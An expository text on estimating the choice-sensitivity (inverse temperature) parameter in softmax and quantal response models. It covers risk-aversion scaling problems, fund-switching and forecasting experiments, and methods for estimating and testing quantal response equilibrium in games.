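Knowing the temperature does not determine the scale of payoffs. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve language models choose between portfolios. A language model scores each possible answer and picks one by the softmax rule, at a temperature the researchers set. For some of the models, they could also read the scores directly. They still had to fix the weight on expected return at 1 before they could say how many units of score corresponded to one unit of payoff. Here, β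 is that number divided by the temperature.

### Risk aversion changes the unit of payoff

Many studies estimate β together with a person's risk aversion. A common utility function for a prize of m dollars is m^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln m when r is 1. Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average prize, and a higher r means more risk aversion. The analyst puts each option's expected utility into the softmax rule. One would expect a higher r to raise the probability of choosing the safer option.

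*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that this often fails. In its example, a person chooses between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 10% and 1 dollar otherwise. The second column of the table gives the result at β = 1. The last two columns replace expected utility with the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person values as much as the gamble.

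| r | Chance of taking the 5 dollars, using expected utility | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Chance of taking the 5 dollars, using certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | $6.90 | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | $2.80 | 90.0% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | $1.93 | 95.6% |
| 1 | 76.9% | $1.51 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 66.9% | $1.11 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 55.6% | $1.03 | 98.2% |

With expected utility, the probability of choosing the safe option peaks at r = 0.75 and then falls back towards 50%, so a person who takes the 5 dollars 67% of the time could have an r of 0.32 or 2. If β is 1, no value of r fits a person who takes the 5 dollars 90% of the time.

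The cause is again the units. Utility is in dollars when r is 0 but in inverse dollars when r is 2, where every prize from 1 to 60 dollars has a utility between −1 and −0.02. Raising r therefore shrinks the payoffs while β stays at 1. Recording the prizes in cents instead of dollars also moves the peak, from 0.75 to about 0.34.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. This holds for the utility function above and for the other standard utility function, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which a person's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on wealth. When they re-estimated risk aversion from an experiment with 253 people, the usual model gave an average r of 0.66, and a model without the problem gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were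 1.46 and 1.87.

Their remedy is to let r itself vary randomly from one choice to the next. A person takes the 5 dollars whenever r is above 0.19, the level at which the two options are equally good. The chance of the safe choice then always rises with average r. However, the noise parameter is measured per unit of risk aversion, so it can't be compared with a β per dollar. The model also gives zero probability to choosing an option that is worse at every r, which people sometimes do.

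Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think part of the criticism goes too far. When two gambles have the same worst outcome and differ only in their better ones, an extremely risk-averse person is nearly indifferent between them, because that person looks almost only at the worst outcome. Such a person can therefore reasonably choose the safer gamble less reliably than a moderately risk-averse person does. This defence does not apply to the example above, where the worst outcomes differ (1 and 5 dollars).

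Certainty equivalents seem the best remedy for anyone who wants to interpret β, because they keep it in units per dollar at every level of risk aversion. Keffert and Schweizer show that certainty equivalents work well with CARA utility, and with other utility functions when one of the two options is a sure sum. With the utility function used here and two risky options, the probability of choosing the safer one can still fall as risk aversion rises. For such cases, they propose a related model in which each option's payoff is minus the amount of money that would make it as good as the best option.

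Fixing the range of utility also works in the example. If 1 dollar has utility 0 and 60 dollars has utility 1, the advantage of the safe option rises steadily with r, from −0.03 at r = 0 to 0.71 at r = 2. Apesteguia and Ballester find that this kind of solution can fail when the gambles have more than three outcomes. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a payoff that is linear in risk aversion, expected return minus a risk coefficient times the average squared return.

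The last remedy is to keep expected utility but estimate β along with r. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, argue that β then absorbs the change in scale and the distortion disappears, unless the analyst imposes one level of noise on tasks whose payoffs have different scales. Keffert and Schweizer's reanalysis is consistent with this. When they imposed one noise level on everybody, the estimates of r bunched in a narrow range, but when they let it differ between people, most estimates agreed with those from better-behaved models.

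This makes the estimate of r usable but leaves β hard to interpret. In the example, a person who takes the 5 dollars 90% of the time could have r = 0.75 and β = 1.73, or r = 2 and β = 3.13, and only choices between other gambles can show which pair is right. The pair with the higher β implies less sensitivity to money when the choice is between 5 and 6 dollars for sure: a person with the first pair would take the 6 dollars 62% of the time, and a person with the second pair only 53%.

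## Estimating the parameter from observed choices of funds and forecasting rules

With the payoff unit fixed, estimation is simplest when the analyst sees both what people chose and what each option paid. Suppose people choose n times between two options whose payoffs differ by Δ, and they pick the better one k times. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the β that makes the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, is

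ln L(β) = k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P), with P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Its slope with respect to β is Δ(k − nP), which is zero when P equals k/n. The estimate and its standard error are therefore

β = ln[k / (n − k)] / Δ and SE = 1 / (Δ √(nP(1 − P)))

If people choose the better option 73 times in 100 and Δ is 1, the estimate of β is ln(73/27), or 0.99, with a standard error of 0.23. If they choose it 99 times, the estimate is 4.6 and the standard error is 1.0.

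The estimate becomes less precise as β rises because mistakes become rare, and only mistakes show how far people are from perfect choice. Raising β from 1 to 2 cuts the expected number of mistakes in 100 choices from 27 to 12, but raising it from 4.6 to 5.6 cuts it only from 1 to 0.4. One mistake in 100 choices gives an estimate of 4.6, and a second would lower it to 3.9. With no mistakes, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so there is no finite estimate. A perfect record in 100 choices shows only that β is probably above 3.5.

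As a percentage of the estimate, though, the two standard errors are nearly the same, at 23% and 22%. The best payoff gap for an experiment lies between these two cases, where people choose correctly about 92% of the time. With that gap, 100 choices give a standard error of 15% of the estimate.

When there are more options or the payoffs vary, each choice adds βU(chosen) − ln Σ exp(βU(b)) to the log-likelihood. At the β that maximizes the likelihood, the total payoff of the options people chose equals the total the model predicts.

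The standard error is calculated as if the choices were independent, so it is too small if the 100 choices come from five people with fixed habits. Pooling the choices also treats everyone as having the same β. If half the people have a β of 0 and the other half a β of 5, the group chooses the better option 75% of the time and the pooled estimate is 1.1, well below the average β of 2.5.

### Switching between funds in the laboratory

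Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra, in *Microfoundations for Switching Behavior in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, ran an experiment to estimate β for market models from observed choices. In June 2010, 91 students at the University of Amsterdam chose repeatedly between two, three or four investment funds. Each student faced two sets of funds, saw ten periods of past returns for each set, and then made 40 choices. After every choice, the student saw the returns of all the funds. Students earned the return of the fund they chose, between 0 and 16 points per period, with 20 points worth one euro.

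The researchers fixed all the returns beforehand, so the students' choices could not affect them. Some funds had purely random returns, and others had returns from simulations of Brock and Hommes's models. A third group had the yearly returns of actual stock indices, and in this group a fund that was ahead tended to stay ahead. The students did not know where the returns came from.

The estimated model uses last period's return as the payoff. Anufriev and colleagues also added a constant α for a preference for fund A, because β alone described the choices between two funds poorly. The table shows their estimates for the last 20 periods. The fourth column gives the gap in last period's returns at which 90% of people would choose the fund with the higher return if α were zero.

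| Two funds with | β per point of return | Standard error | Gap for 90% | How often students chose the period's best fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random returns | 0.133 | 0.032 | 16.5 points | 52% |
| Simulated, cyclical returns | 0.365 | 0.035 | 6.0 points | 83% |
| Stock-index returns | 4.409 | 0.370 | 0.5 points | 72% |

The estimates of β range from 2.7 to 88 per euro, a 33-fold difference. The more likely explanation is that choosing the fund that did best last period helped with the stock-index funds but was useless with the random ones. When the researchers added a third index fund, which made last period's winner a less reliable guide, β fell to 1.97. Differences between the students are an unlikely explanation, since they came from one university and their choices hardly depended on whether they had already faced another set of funds.

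Estimates of β can differ between markets even when people behave the same way. Suppose a return gap of g between two options last period predicts a gap of ρg next period, and people respond to the predicted gap with sensitivity b. The log odds of choosing the option with the higher past return are then bρg, so an analyst who uses last period's returns as the payoff estimates bρ. If ρ is 0.9 in one market and 0.03 in another, the two estimates differ by a factor of 30 although b is the same. A β fitted to past performance may therefore reflect how well past returns predict future ones as much as how strongly people respond to predicted returns, and it should not be carried over to a market with a different ρ.

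This explanation must be incomplete, because β was clearly above zero even for the random funds, where the true ρ was zero and students were responding to a pattern that did not exist.

The leaning towards fund A, α, also needs to be expressed in points of return. With random returns, α was 0.693, so 67% chose A after a tie, and fund B needed to have earned 5.2 points more than A to attract half the students. With the index funds, α was similar, at 0.626, but a lead of 0.14 points for fund B was enough to offset it.

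For the cyclical funds, even a model with both β and α was too simple. Students responded strongly to fund A's last return (2.6 per point) and hardly at all to fund B's (0.1 per point). They seem to have stayed with B, which usually paid more, until A's return jumped.

The simulated funds also allow students to be compared with the traders in the models. The cyclical returns came from a simulation with β = 3.9. The researchers multiplied its profits by 4 to get points, so the simulated traders' sensitivity was about 0.98 per point. Students who saw those returns had an estimated β of 0.37, or 0.43 without the leaning. For another simulation, with β = 450, the researchers multiplied profits by 75, so the traders' sensitivity was 6 per point. Only about 40% of the students choosing among its three funds picked the previous period's best one, compared with 33% under random choice.

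### Fees and inertia

Switching was free in the Amsterdam experiment. Three of the same researchers later added fees in an experiment with 381 business students in Dijon, reported in *Fee Structure and Mutual Fund Choice* (Anufriev, Bao and colleagues, 2019). They told the students exactly how returns were generated and that past returns did not help predict future ones. After fees, fund A earned an average of 3% per period and fund B earned 4%, with equal risk, so the best plan was to hold B for all 15 periods of a block. In most versions of the experiment, students chose B in about 7 to 11 periods.

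The students still chased returns. In the versions without an entry fee, β was between 8.7 and 13.0 per unit of return, where one unit is 100%, or 0.087 to 0.130 per percentage point. At 0.09 per percentage point, if students were otherwise evenly split, 43% would choose B when it had just earned 3 percentage points less than A, and 61% would choose it when it had just earned 5 percentage points more. These values are numerically close to the 0.133 for random funds in Amsterdam, but the units differ, since a point there was five euro cents and here it is one percent of the student's accumulated wealth.

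A running fee changed what students treated as the payoff. When neither fund charged a fee, they chose B 8.4 times and A 6.5 times per block on average. When A instead returned 5% and charged a 2% fee, its net return was still 3%, but students chose A 8.2 times and B 6.6 times. With the expected net return as the payoff, the two-option formula gives a β of 0.25 per percentage point for the first pair of averages and −0.21 for the second. If the payoff is the return before fees, the second value becomes +0.21. An analyst who assumes that investors subtract fees correctly could therefore conclude that they prefer lower returns.

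Entry fees had a different effect because they made switching expensive. A 13% fee for entering fund B took about eight periods to earn back. With this fee, the median student switched once per block, compared with 2.5 to 6.5 times in the versions without an entry fee. The estimated β on last period's return dropped to between −0.5 and 4.6 per unit of return. Much of this drop reflects a sensible reluctance to pay twice, although students paid the 13% fee more than once in 24% of the blocks.

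The log odds of moving to another fund can be written as

β(g − c) − h

where g is the expected gain over the time the person plans to stay, c is the cost of moving, and h is habit. A cost of moving counts in proportion to β, while habit does not. If everyone faces the same cost, the data reveal only the sum βc + h, so separating fees from habit requires fees that vary. Leaving out both terms can make people look insensitive to payoff, or even push β below zero, as in the earlier example of the investor with a default fund.

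### New money in mutual funds

Existing holdings are a poor guide to investors' preferences because exit fees and taxes can keep a fully rational investor in the worse fund. New money faces fewer such obstacles. In *Estimating the Intensity of Choice in a Dynamic Mutual Fund Allocation Decision*, Goldbaum and Mizrach (2008) therefore studied how investors divided new money between 161 actively managed American funds and 37 index funds, all of which held similar large-company shares.

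Fund reports give total inflows without separating new money from money switched from the other type of fund. To tell the two apart, Goldbaum and Mizrach assumed that a fixed fraction of the money leaving each type of fund goes to the other type. They then estimated these fractions together with β, using annual data up to 2003.

The payoff is the expected utility of wealth, calculated from each type's past average return and variance. With relative risk aversion of 1, 2 and 4, β is 0.91, 1.93 and 6.53 per unit of utility. Because the unit of utility changes with risk aversion, a higher β here does not mean that investors respond more strongly to returns. Goldbaum and Mizrach convert the estimates into the extra return that would raise inflows to passive funds by 1%, which is 26, 34 and 83 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so the response to return is weakest where β is highest.

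The case with risk aversion of 2 fits best. In summary, Goldbaum and Mizrach say that 34 basis points of additional return lead such investors to move 1% of their money from active to passive funds. However, their calculation uses inflows, and it starts from a point where passive funds already attract about 90% of them. At that point, a 1% rise for 34 basis points implies a β of roughly 0.3 per percentage point of annual return.

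With an inverse temperature of 0.3 per percentage point, the difference in average returns explains only a small part of passive funds' lead over active funds in attracting new money. Passive funds returned 10.49% a year on average, and active funds returned 9.70%. This gap of 0.79 points would bring passive funds about 56% of new money, but they attracted more than 90% of net inflows over the decade.

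The standard error also understates the uncertainty. Goldbaum and Mizrach relied on a few large funds for gross flows, and the four active ones held only 18% of the active funds' assets. They left out Fidelity Magellan, the largest active fund, because its flows were erratic. Including it raises β from 1.93 to 2.50, a change of three standard errors.

### Forecasting rules behind survey answers

Market models more often have people choose between forecasting rules than between funds, but nobody records which rule a person uses. In *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations*, Branch inferred the rules from a University of Michigan survey that asks American households how much prices will rise over the next 12 months. The data contain 129,950 answers from 1977 to 1993.

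Branch assumed that each household uses one of three rules. The naive rule repeats the latest monthly inflation rate, expressed as an annual rate. The adaptive rule moves the previous forecast about a fifth of the way towards the latest rate. The third rule is a statistical model that also uses unemployment, money growth and interest rates. A household's answer is its rule's forecast plus a normally distributed error. The probability of an answer is therefore a weighted sum,

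Σ n(j) × (probability of the answer under rule j)

where n(j), the share of households using rule j, follows the softmax rule. The payoff is minus the squared forecast error, so β is per squared percentage point.

This likelihood is based on much less information than a list of choices would provide. The estimated error in the answers has a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points. If two rules' forecasts are 2 points apart, even an answer that exactly matches one of them raises the odds of that rule by only about 1%. The large sample makes up for this only if the assumptions about the rules and the errors are right.

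When Branch's model did not allow for households preferring some rules regardless of their errors, the estimate of β on the latest squared error was 0.459. At that value, 80% of households choosing between a rule that had just missed by 1 point and one that had missed by 2 would choose the more accurate rule. When he added a constant for each rule to capture such preferences, the estimate fell to 0.0079, which lowers that share to 50.6%. The response to older errors fell less, from 0.036 to 0.014, so it was weaker than the response to the latest error in the first version but stronger in the second.

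In the Amsterdam experiment, adding a leaning changed β by less than a fifth for the index funds and by a third for the random ones. The survey estimate is probably more fragile because the naive rule is usually the least accurate. Its share of users could be small because people respond strongly to errors or because they dislike the rule, and the two explanations differ only in how much the shares should move over time. The shares swing between zero and 100% in the version without leanings, but with leanings they stay near 52% for the statistical model, 41% for the adaptive rule and 7% for the naive one.

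Branch's tests reject both the model without leanings and the model in which forecast errors do not matter, so there is evidence of some switching. The value of β is much less certain. Only differences between the constants matter, so Branch had to set one to zero. The choice of constant should not affect β, yet the estimate ranges from 0.0072 to 0.0113 depending on that choice. The reported standard error is 0.059 in one version and 0.00000001 in another, so neither is a reliable measure of precision.

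The results also depend on which forecasting rules are included. When Branch replaced the statistical model with a "rational" forecast, defined as actual future inflation plus noise, the adaptive rule's share rose to 89% and β on the latest error was 0.0057.

### Forecasting experiments

Laboratory experiments on forecasting give the analyst more control over the setting, but the participants' rules are still hidden. Participants earn money for predicting the price of an asset, and their predictions influence that price. Gomez and Piccillo (2019) recount in *Diverse Risk Preferences and Heterogeneous Expectations in an Asset Pricing Model* that participants relied on different simple rules, and that the same set-up could produce either slow convergence to the fundamental value or large departures from it.

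In 2012, Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes showed that a model of switching between such rules could reproduce these different price patterns. They calibrated the model to the experimental data, choosing β so that simulated prices resembled the observed ones. The interpretation of this value also depends on two other features of the model.

The first is memory. In their model, the payoff is a sum of past performance, with each period counting η times as much as the one after it. If η is 0.5 and one rule is always better by 1 unit, the gap in payoffs grows to 2 units. Gomez and Piccillo use a weighted average instead, so the gap stays at 1. To produce the same long-run behaviour in a softmax model, β has to be twice as large with the average as with the sum. A reader comparing two values of β therefore has to check whether each model sums or averages performance, as well as whether it squares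 the errors.

Second, only some people reconsider their rule each period. Suppose two rules start with equal shares, 10% of people reconsider, and 90% of those choose the better rule. The better rule's share then rises from 50% to 54%. An analyst who assumed that everyone had reconsidered would estimate β at about one-fourteenth of its true value. Over a short period, a high β with slow updating can therefore look much like a low β with fast updating.

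The Amsterdam fund experiment recorded students' choices, so it can be used to check the memory assumption. For the cyclical funds, Anufriev and colleagues estimated β at 1.21 per point on the most recent return, −0.74 on the one before, 0.24 on the third and −0.31 on the fourth. If memory faded steadily, all four values would be positive and would shrink with each earlier return. The students seem to have followed the cycle instead, which a single β with a memory parameter cannot describe.

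Gomez and Piccillo's own model produces a mixture of rules without β. Each person always chooses the rule with the best balance between average accuracy and variability, and people differ only in risk aversion, with values taken from survey-based estimates. If an analyst fitted the softmax rule to the share of people using each rule in such a market, β would measure how widely risk aversion varies between people, even though nobody chooses at random.

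## Estimating the parameter from play in games

In the fund experiments, the researchers fixed the returns beforehand, so an analyst could calculate every payoff gap without knowing what other people chose. In a game, payoffs depend on the other players' choices, which also depend on β. McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (QRE) deals with this by assuming that every player follows a noisy choice rule and has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each move.

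### Solving one game

If the noisy rule is softmax, the model is called logit QRE. Player i chooses move a with probability

P(i, a) = exp(βU(i, a; P)) / Σ exp(βU(i, b; P))

where U(i, a; P) is the expected payoff of move a when the other players choose according to the probabilities P. Since P appears on both sides, a logit QRE is a fixed point: if players believe P and respond by the softmax rule, their choices reproduce P.

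The standard example is matching pennies, in which one player gains when the two players' choices match and the other gains when they differ, as with a goalkeeper and a penalty taker. In the version below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up pays the row player 9q on average and Down pays 1 − q, a gap of 10q − 1. Left pays the column player 1 − p and Right pays p, a gap of 1 − 2p. The logit QRE therefore solves

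p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(10q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour, both gaps are zero, so p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. At β = 1 the solution is about p = 0.89 and q = 0.31. If q = 0.31, Up pays 2.1 more than Down, so the row player chooses Up 89% of the time. Right then pays 0.79 more than Left, so the column player chooses Left 31% of the time, which matches the initial value of q.

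| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Without bound | 50% | 10% |

As β increases, the probability of Up rises to about 90% near β = 1.2 and then falls back to 50%. At low β, the row player is drawn to the large prize and the column player hardly reacts. At high β, the column player avoids Left so reliably that the prize is rarely available. The row player's choices alone cannot determine β, because the probability of Up is 83% at both β = 0.5 and β = 2.5. The column player's choices can distinguish these two values, because the probability of Left is 42% at β = 0.5 and 16% at β = 2.5.

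In Nash equilibrium, replacing the 9 with a 4 or a 1 would not change how often the row player chooses Up, since p has to stay at 0.5 to keep the column player indifferent. In a 1995 experiment with these three prizes, Jack Ochs found that row players chose Up more often when the prize was larger. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey show that logit QRE predicts this effect but exaggerates it.

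### Two estimators

*Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares the two usual ways of estimating β from such data. In the first, the analyst picks a value of β, finds the equilibrium by solving for the fixed point p(β) and q(β), and calculates the log-likelihood of both players' choices from these probabilities. The analyst repeats this for other values of β and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood.

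The second method, which Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed in 2005 for auction data, avoids solving for equilibrium. If players have correct beliefs, the observed frequencies of their moves are an estimate of those beliefs. The analyst uses these frequencies to calculate the expected payoff of each move, treats the payoffs as fixed, and estimates β with the likelihood for single choices from the previous section.

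Suppose 100 row players choose Up 80 times and 100 column players choose Left 30 times. In the second method, the estimated payoff gap is 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 for row players and 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for column players, and the best-fitting β is 0.78. Solving for equilibrium instead gives 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.18. With this much data, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

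The two estimates would still differ in a larger sample with the same frequencies, because 80% Up and 30% Left is not an equilibrium for any β. Bland and Turocy prove that the estimates agree exactly when the observed frequencies form a logit QRE. The plug-in method therefore gives the right answer in large samples if the model is correct. Otherwise, the two methods can differ at any sample size.

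### When the two estimates disagree

Bland and Turocy applied both methods to Ochs's game with a prize of 4, where Nash play is 50% Up and 20% Left. McKelvey and Palfrey had divided the data into four blocks of periods and rescaled the payoffs. The values of β below are per unit of these rescaled payoffs.

| Periods | Up | Left | β, solving for equilibrium | β, plugging in payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
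| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

In the last block, the equilibrium method estimates perfect Nash play, while the plug-in method estimates random choice. Up was the better move for row players, but they chose it less than half the time. That made Left the better move for column players, who mostly chose Right. Since both groups chose their worse move more often, the plug-in method sets β to zero, the lowest value allowed. The equilibrium method selects the point on the curve of solutions closest to the observed play, which is the Nash equilibrium.

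I would not take either value as a measure of sensitivity. In a Nash equilibrium where players mix their moves, all the moves a player uses have the same expected payoff, so even a very sensitive player has no reason to prefer any of them. Close to such an equilibrium, a few choices can change which move is better, which can drop the plug-in estimate to zero. The equilibrium estimate depends on the model's assumption that only very sensitive players would end up near the equilibrium.

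Bland and Turocy also simulated an auction in which two people bid for an object and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder had one of six possible values for the object, and each simulated sample contained 40 bids for each value. The possible values were slightly higher in one version of the auction than in the other.

| True β | Plug-in estimate, low values | Plug-in estimate, high values | Equilibrium estimate, low values | Equilibrium estimate, high values |
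|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.84 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| 8 | 7.39 | 7.49 | 8.10 | 7.95 |
| 16 | 12.90 | 15.02 | 16.10 | 16.20 |

These are medians over 200 samples. The bidders followed the model exactly, so the plug-in method's errors come from calculating payoffs with a limited number of bids. At a true β of 16, an analyst using that method could conclude that bidders were noisier in the low-value auction, although β was the same in both. Bland and Turocy find that the method usually underestimates β but can overestimate it in some games.

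They recommend always solving for equilibrium in two-player games, where speed is rarely a problem. Their program traced the solutions for an auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes. The plug-in method is still a useful check, because a large gap between the two estimates may mean that play is not close to any logit QRE.

### Following the right branch of solutions

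The matching pennies game has one solution for each β, but other games can have several. Suppose two people each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each chooses A with probability p, the payoff gap is 2p − (1 − p), so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 1)))

Below a β of about 3.1, this equation has one solution, in which people choose A at least half the time. At β = 4 it has three, in which people choose A 99.97%, 23.5% and 2.4% of the time. The first lies on a curve that starts at β = 0, where both moves are equally likely. McKelvey and Palfrey called this curve the principal branch. The other two lie on a separate branch, which never reaches β = 0.

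Following only the principal branch can give a badly wrong estimate of β. If people choose B 97% of the time, the closest point on that branch is p = 0.5, so the estimate is zero. The other branch fits the data perfectly with β = 3.8. The plug-in method also gives 3.8, because it uses the payoffs people actually faced and doesn't require choosing between equilibria.

To trace a branch, Bland and Turocy start from a known solution, such as equal probabilities at β = 0. The program calculates the direction of the curve, takes a short step that way, and corrects the result until it satisfies the equations again. If the correction is quick, the next step can be longer. The program has to measure its progress by distance along the curve, because a branch can turn back towards lower β, and a program that only raised β would miss the turn. It calculates the likelihood as it goes, with almost no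 extra computation.

Each of the other branches connects two Nash equilibria, so the analyst can start from one of them at a very high β. In some games two branches cross. The calculated direction then reverses sign, and a program that does not check for this gets stuck at the crossing. Gambit, a free game theory software package, includes routines for tracing solutions and estimating β.

### Multiplying the stakes

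If people have a stable β when payoffs are measured in cents, multiplying every payoff by four should have the same effect as multiplying β by four. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in an experiment published in 2000. Their game A was the matching pennies game above with each payoff unit worth 10 cents, so the large prize was 90 cents. Game B multiplied only the column player's payoffs by four, and game C multiplied both players' payoffs by four. Game D was game A with the large prize cut to 40 cents.

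If β were 1 per 10 cents, moving from game A to game C would lower the probability of Up from 89% to 74% and the probability of Left from 31% to 13%. From any starting β above about 1.2, both probabilities should move towards the Nash equilibrium. The table averages the session results that Goeree and colleagues list and gives two calculations of the share of Left at which Up and Down are equally good for the row player.

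| Game | Up | Left | Indifference point if only money counts | Indifference point with risk aversion of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.2% | 22.7% | 10% | 22.2% |
| B | 63.0% | 24.5% | 10% | 22.2% |
| C | 59.3% | 25.5% | 10% | 22.2% |
| D | 55.0% | 32.5% | 20% | 31.2% |

From game A to game C, the frequency of Up moved five points closer to its Nash value of 50%, but the frequency of Left moved slightly further from its Nash value of 10%. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber concluded that the predicted effects of larger payoffs did not appear in their data.

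If players care only about expected money, the model already fails in game A. Matching the 22.7% share of Left requires a β of about 1.6 per 10 cents. At that value, the model predicts that row players choose Up 88% of the time, but they chose it 64% of the time, as if they valued 90 cents at less than nine times 10 cents.

Goeree and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Using the power utility function from the section on payoff units, they estimate r at 0.43 for these games. A prize nine times as large then has only 9^0.57, or 3.5, times the utility, which moves the row player's indifference point to 22.2% Left. Quadrupling the stakes multiplies utility by 4^0.57, or 2.2, so it sharpens choice much less than if utility were proportional to money. At the estimated parameters, the model predicts almost no change in play between games B and C, and play changed little in the data.

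The indifference points match the observed shares of Left partly because r was estimated from the same games. Better evidence is that separate estimates for other experiments are nearly identical, at 0.42 for Ochs's three games and 0.44 for a new game that Goeree and colleagues ran. Ochs had paid participants in lottery tickets, which in theory makes people behave as if they were risk neutral, but this does not seem to have worked.

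β was much less stable than r. The estimates of 1/β were 0.010 for Ochs's games, 0.150 for the new game and 0.042 for games A to D, which correspond to β of about 100, 7 and 24. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures are responsible. An analyst could reasonably use the estimate of r from one of these experiments to predict behaviour in another, but would have little basis for doing the same with β.

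### Whether QRE can fail

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE in its general form can fit any choice frequencies in a single game, as long as every move has some chance of being chosen. A good fit to one game is therefore not evidence for the general model, however many times that game is repeated.

Haile and colleagues use the random-utility version of the model, in which disturbances to payoffs average zero. In logit QRE, these disturbances are also independent and identically distributed. Haile and colleagues find that dropping either of these two conditions, while keeping the other, is enough to let the model fit any data.

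For example, suppose one move pays 2 and another pays 1, and an analyst wants the model to predict that people choose the worse move 90% of the time. The analyst sets the disturbance to the better move's payoff at zero. The disturbance to the worse move's payoff is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%, which averages zero. The worse move then has a perceived payoff of 3 90% of the time, so the model predicts that people choose it that often. The same method works for any other percentage.

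Haile and colleagues accept that logit QRE restricts behaviour, but how much it does so depends on the game. In the matching pennies game, all the solutions lie on a single curve, and most combinations of p and q are far from it. In the game with moves A and B, if both players choose A equally often, the model can fit any share of A except those between 33% and 50% with some value of β. A perfect fit in that game is almost no evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the range of outcomes the model allows in a game before interpreting its fit.

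In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to QRE as economists use it, because nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed disturbances. They also point to regular QRE, a version they proposed in 2005 that does not need a formula such as softmax. It requires that a move become more likely when its payoff rises, that people choose better moves more often than worse ones, and that small changes in payoffs do not cause jumps in behaviour.

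These conditions rule out all but a fifth of the possible combinations of p and q in the matching pennies game. Up must have a probability of at least 50%. If it were lower, Left would be the column player's better move and would have a probability above 50%. Up would then be the row player's better move, so its probability would have to be above 50%, a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that Left must have a probability between 10% and 50%.

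Regular QRE can also fail to match observed play. Goeree and colleagues ran a new game in which each player had a safe move paying 160 or 200 cents and a risky move paying 10 or 370 cents. They prove that if players care only about expected money, column players must choose their risky move at least half the time in any QRE with symmetric errors. This holds for every β and does not depend on the softmax formula. In the experiment, column players chose the risky move 35% of the time, and the safe move was more popular in all six sessions.

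Goeree and colleagues again account for the result with risk aversion. They also measured risk aversion separately, which makes the added parameter less suspect than one introduced only to improve the fit. The same participants made ten choices between lotteries built from the game's payoffs, and these choices gave an r of 0.31. With that value and the noise estimated from the lottery choices, the model's prediction for the game was close to the observed frequencies.

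### Testing the softmax form

Haile and colleagues suggest testing QRE by holding the distribution of errors fixed across related games. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024, Bank of Canada working paper) turns this idea into a test that doesn't assume a particular utility function or softmax errors.

In one experiment, 100 students at the University of Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies. One of each player's payoffs varied between 10 and 48 euros from round to round, and the others stayed at 8 or 16 euros. If m is player 1's variable payoff and q is the probability that player 2 chooses the first move, player 1's expected gain from choosing the first move is mq − 8 euros. This gain is zero when m is 16 and q is 50%, and when m is 32 and q is 25%. If player 1 responds only to expected money and the errors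 do not change between games, player 1 must choose the first move with the same probability in both cases.

Hoelzemann and colleagues' test does not assume that utility is proportional to money. They change player 2's payoff, which alters q, while keeping player 1's own payoffs fixed. Player 1's gain in expected utility is linear in q, so they can trace how choice probability responds to the gain. The response curve should be the same when player 1's payoffs are different, and the test checks whether it is.

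| Assumptions | Share of participants for whom the test rejects noisy response to payoffs |
|---|---|
| Utility proportional to money, softmax errors | 70% |
| Only one of these assumptions | about 50% |
| Flexible utility and flexible errors | 30% |

The test therefore does not reject the flexible version for 70% of participants. With 200 choices per person, it tends to reject somewhat too often. In simulations of players who responded to payoffs as the model assumes, it rejected the model 8% to 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Some of the rejections for the remaining 30% may thus be mistaken.

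These individual tests check whether each person responds to the frequencies they actually faced. When Hoelzemann and colleagues pooled everyone's data and tested the full equilibrium model, they rejected it under every set of assumptions, including the most flexible. With 20,000 choices, such a test can detect small departures from the model. The versions with flexible errors still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement in fit over random choice, so QRE was a good, though not exact, approximation in this game.

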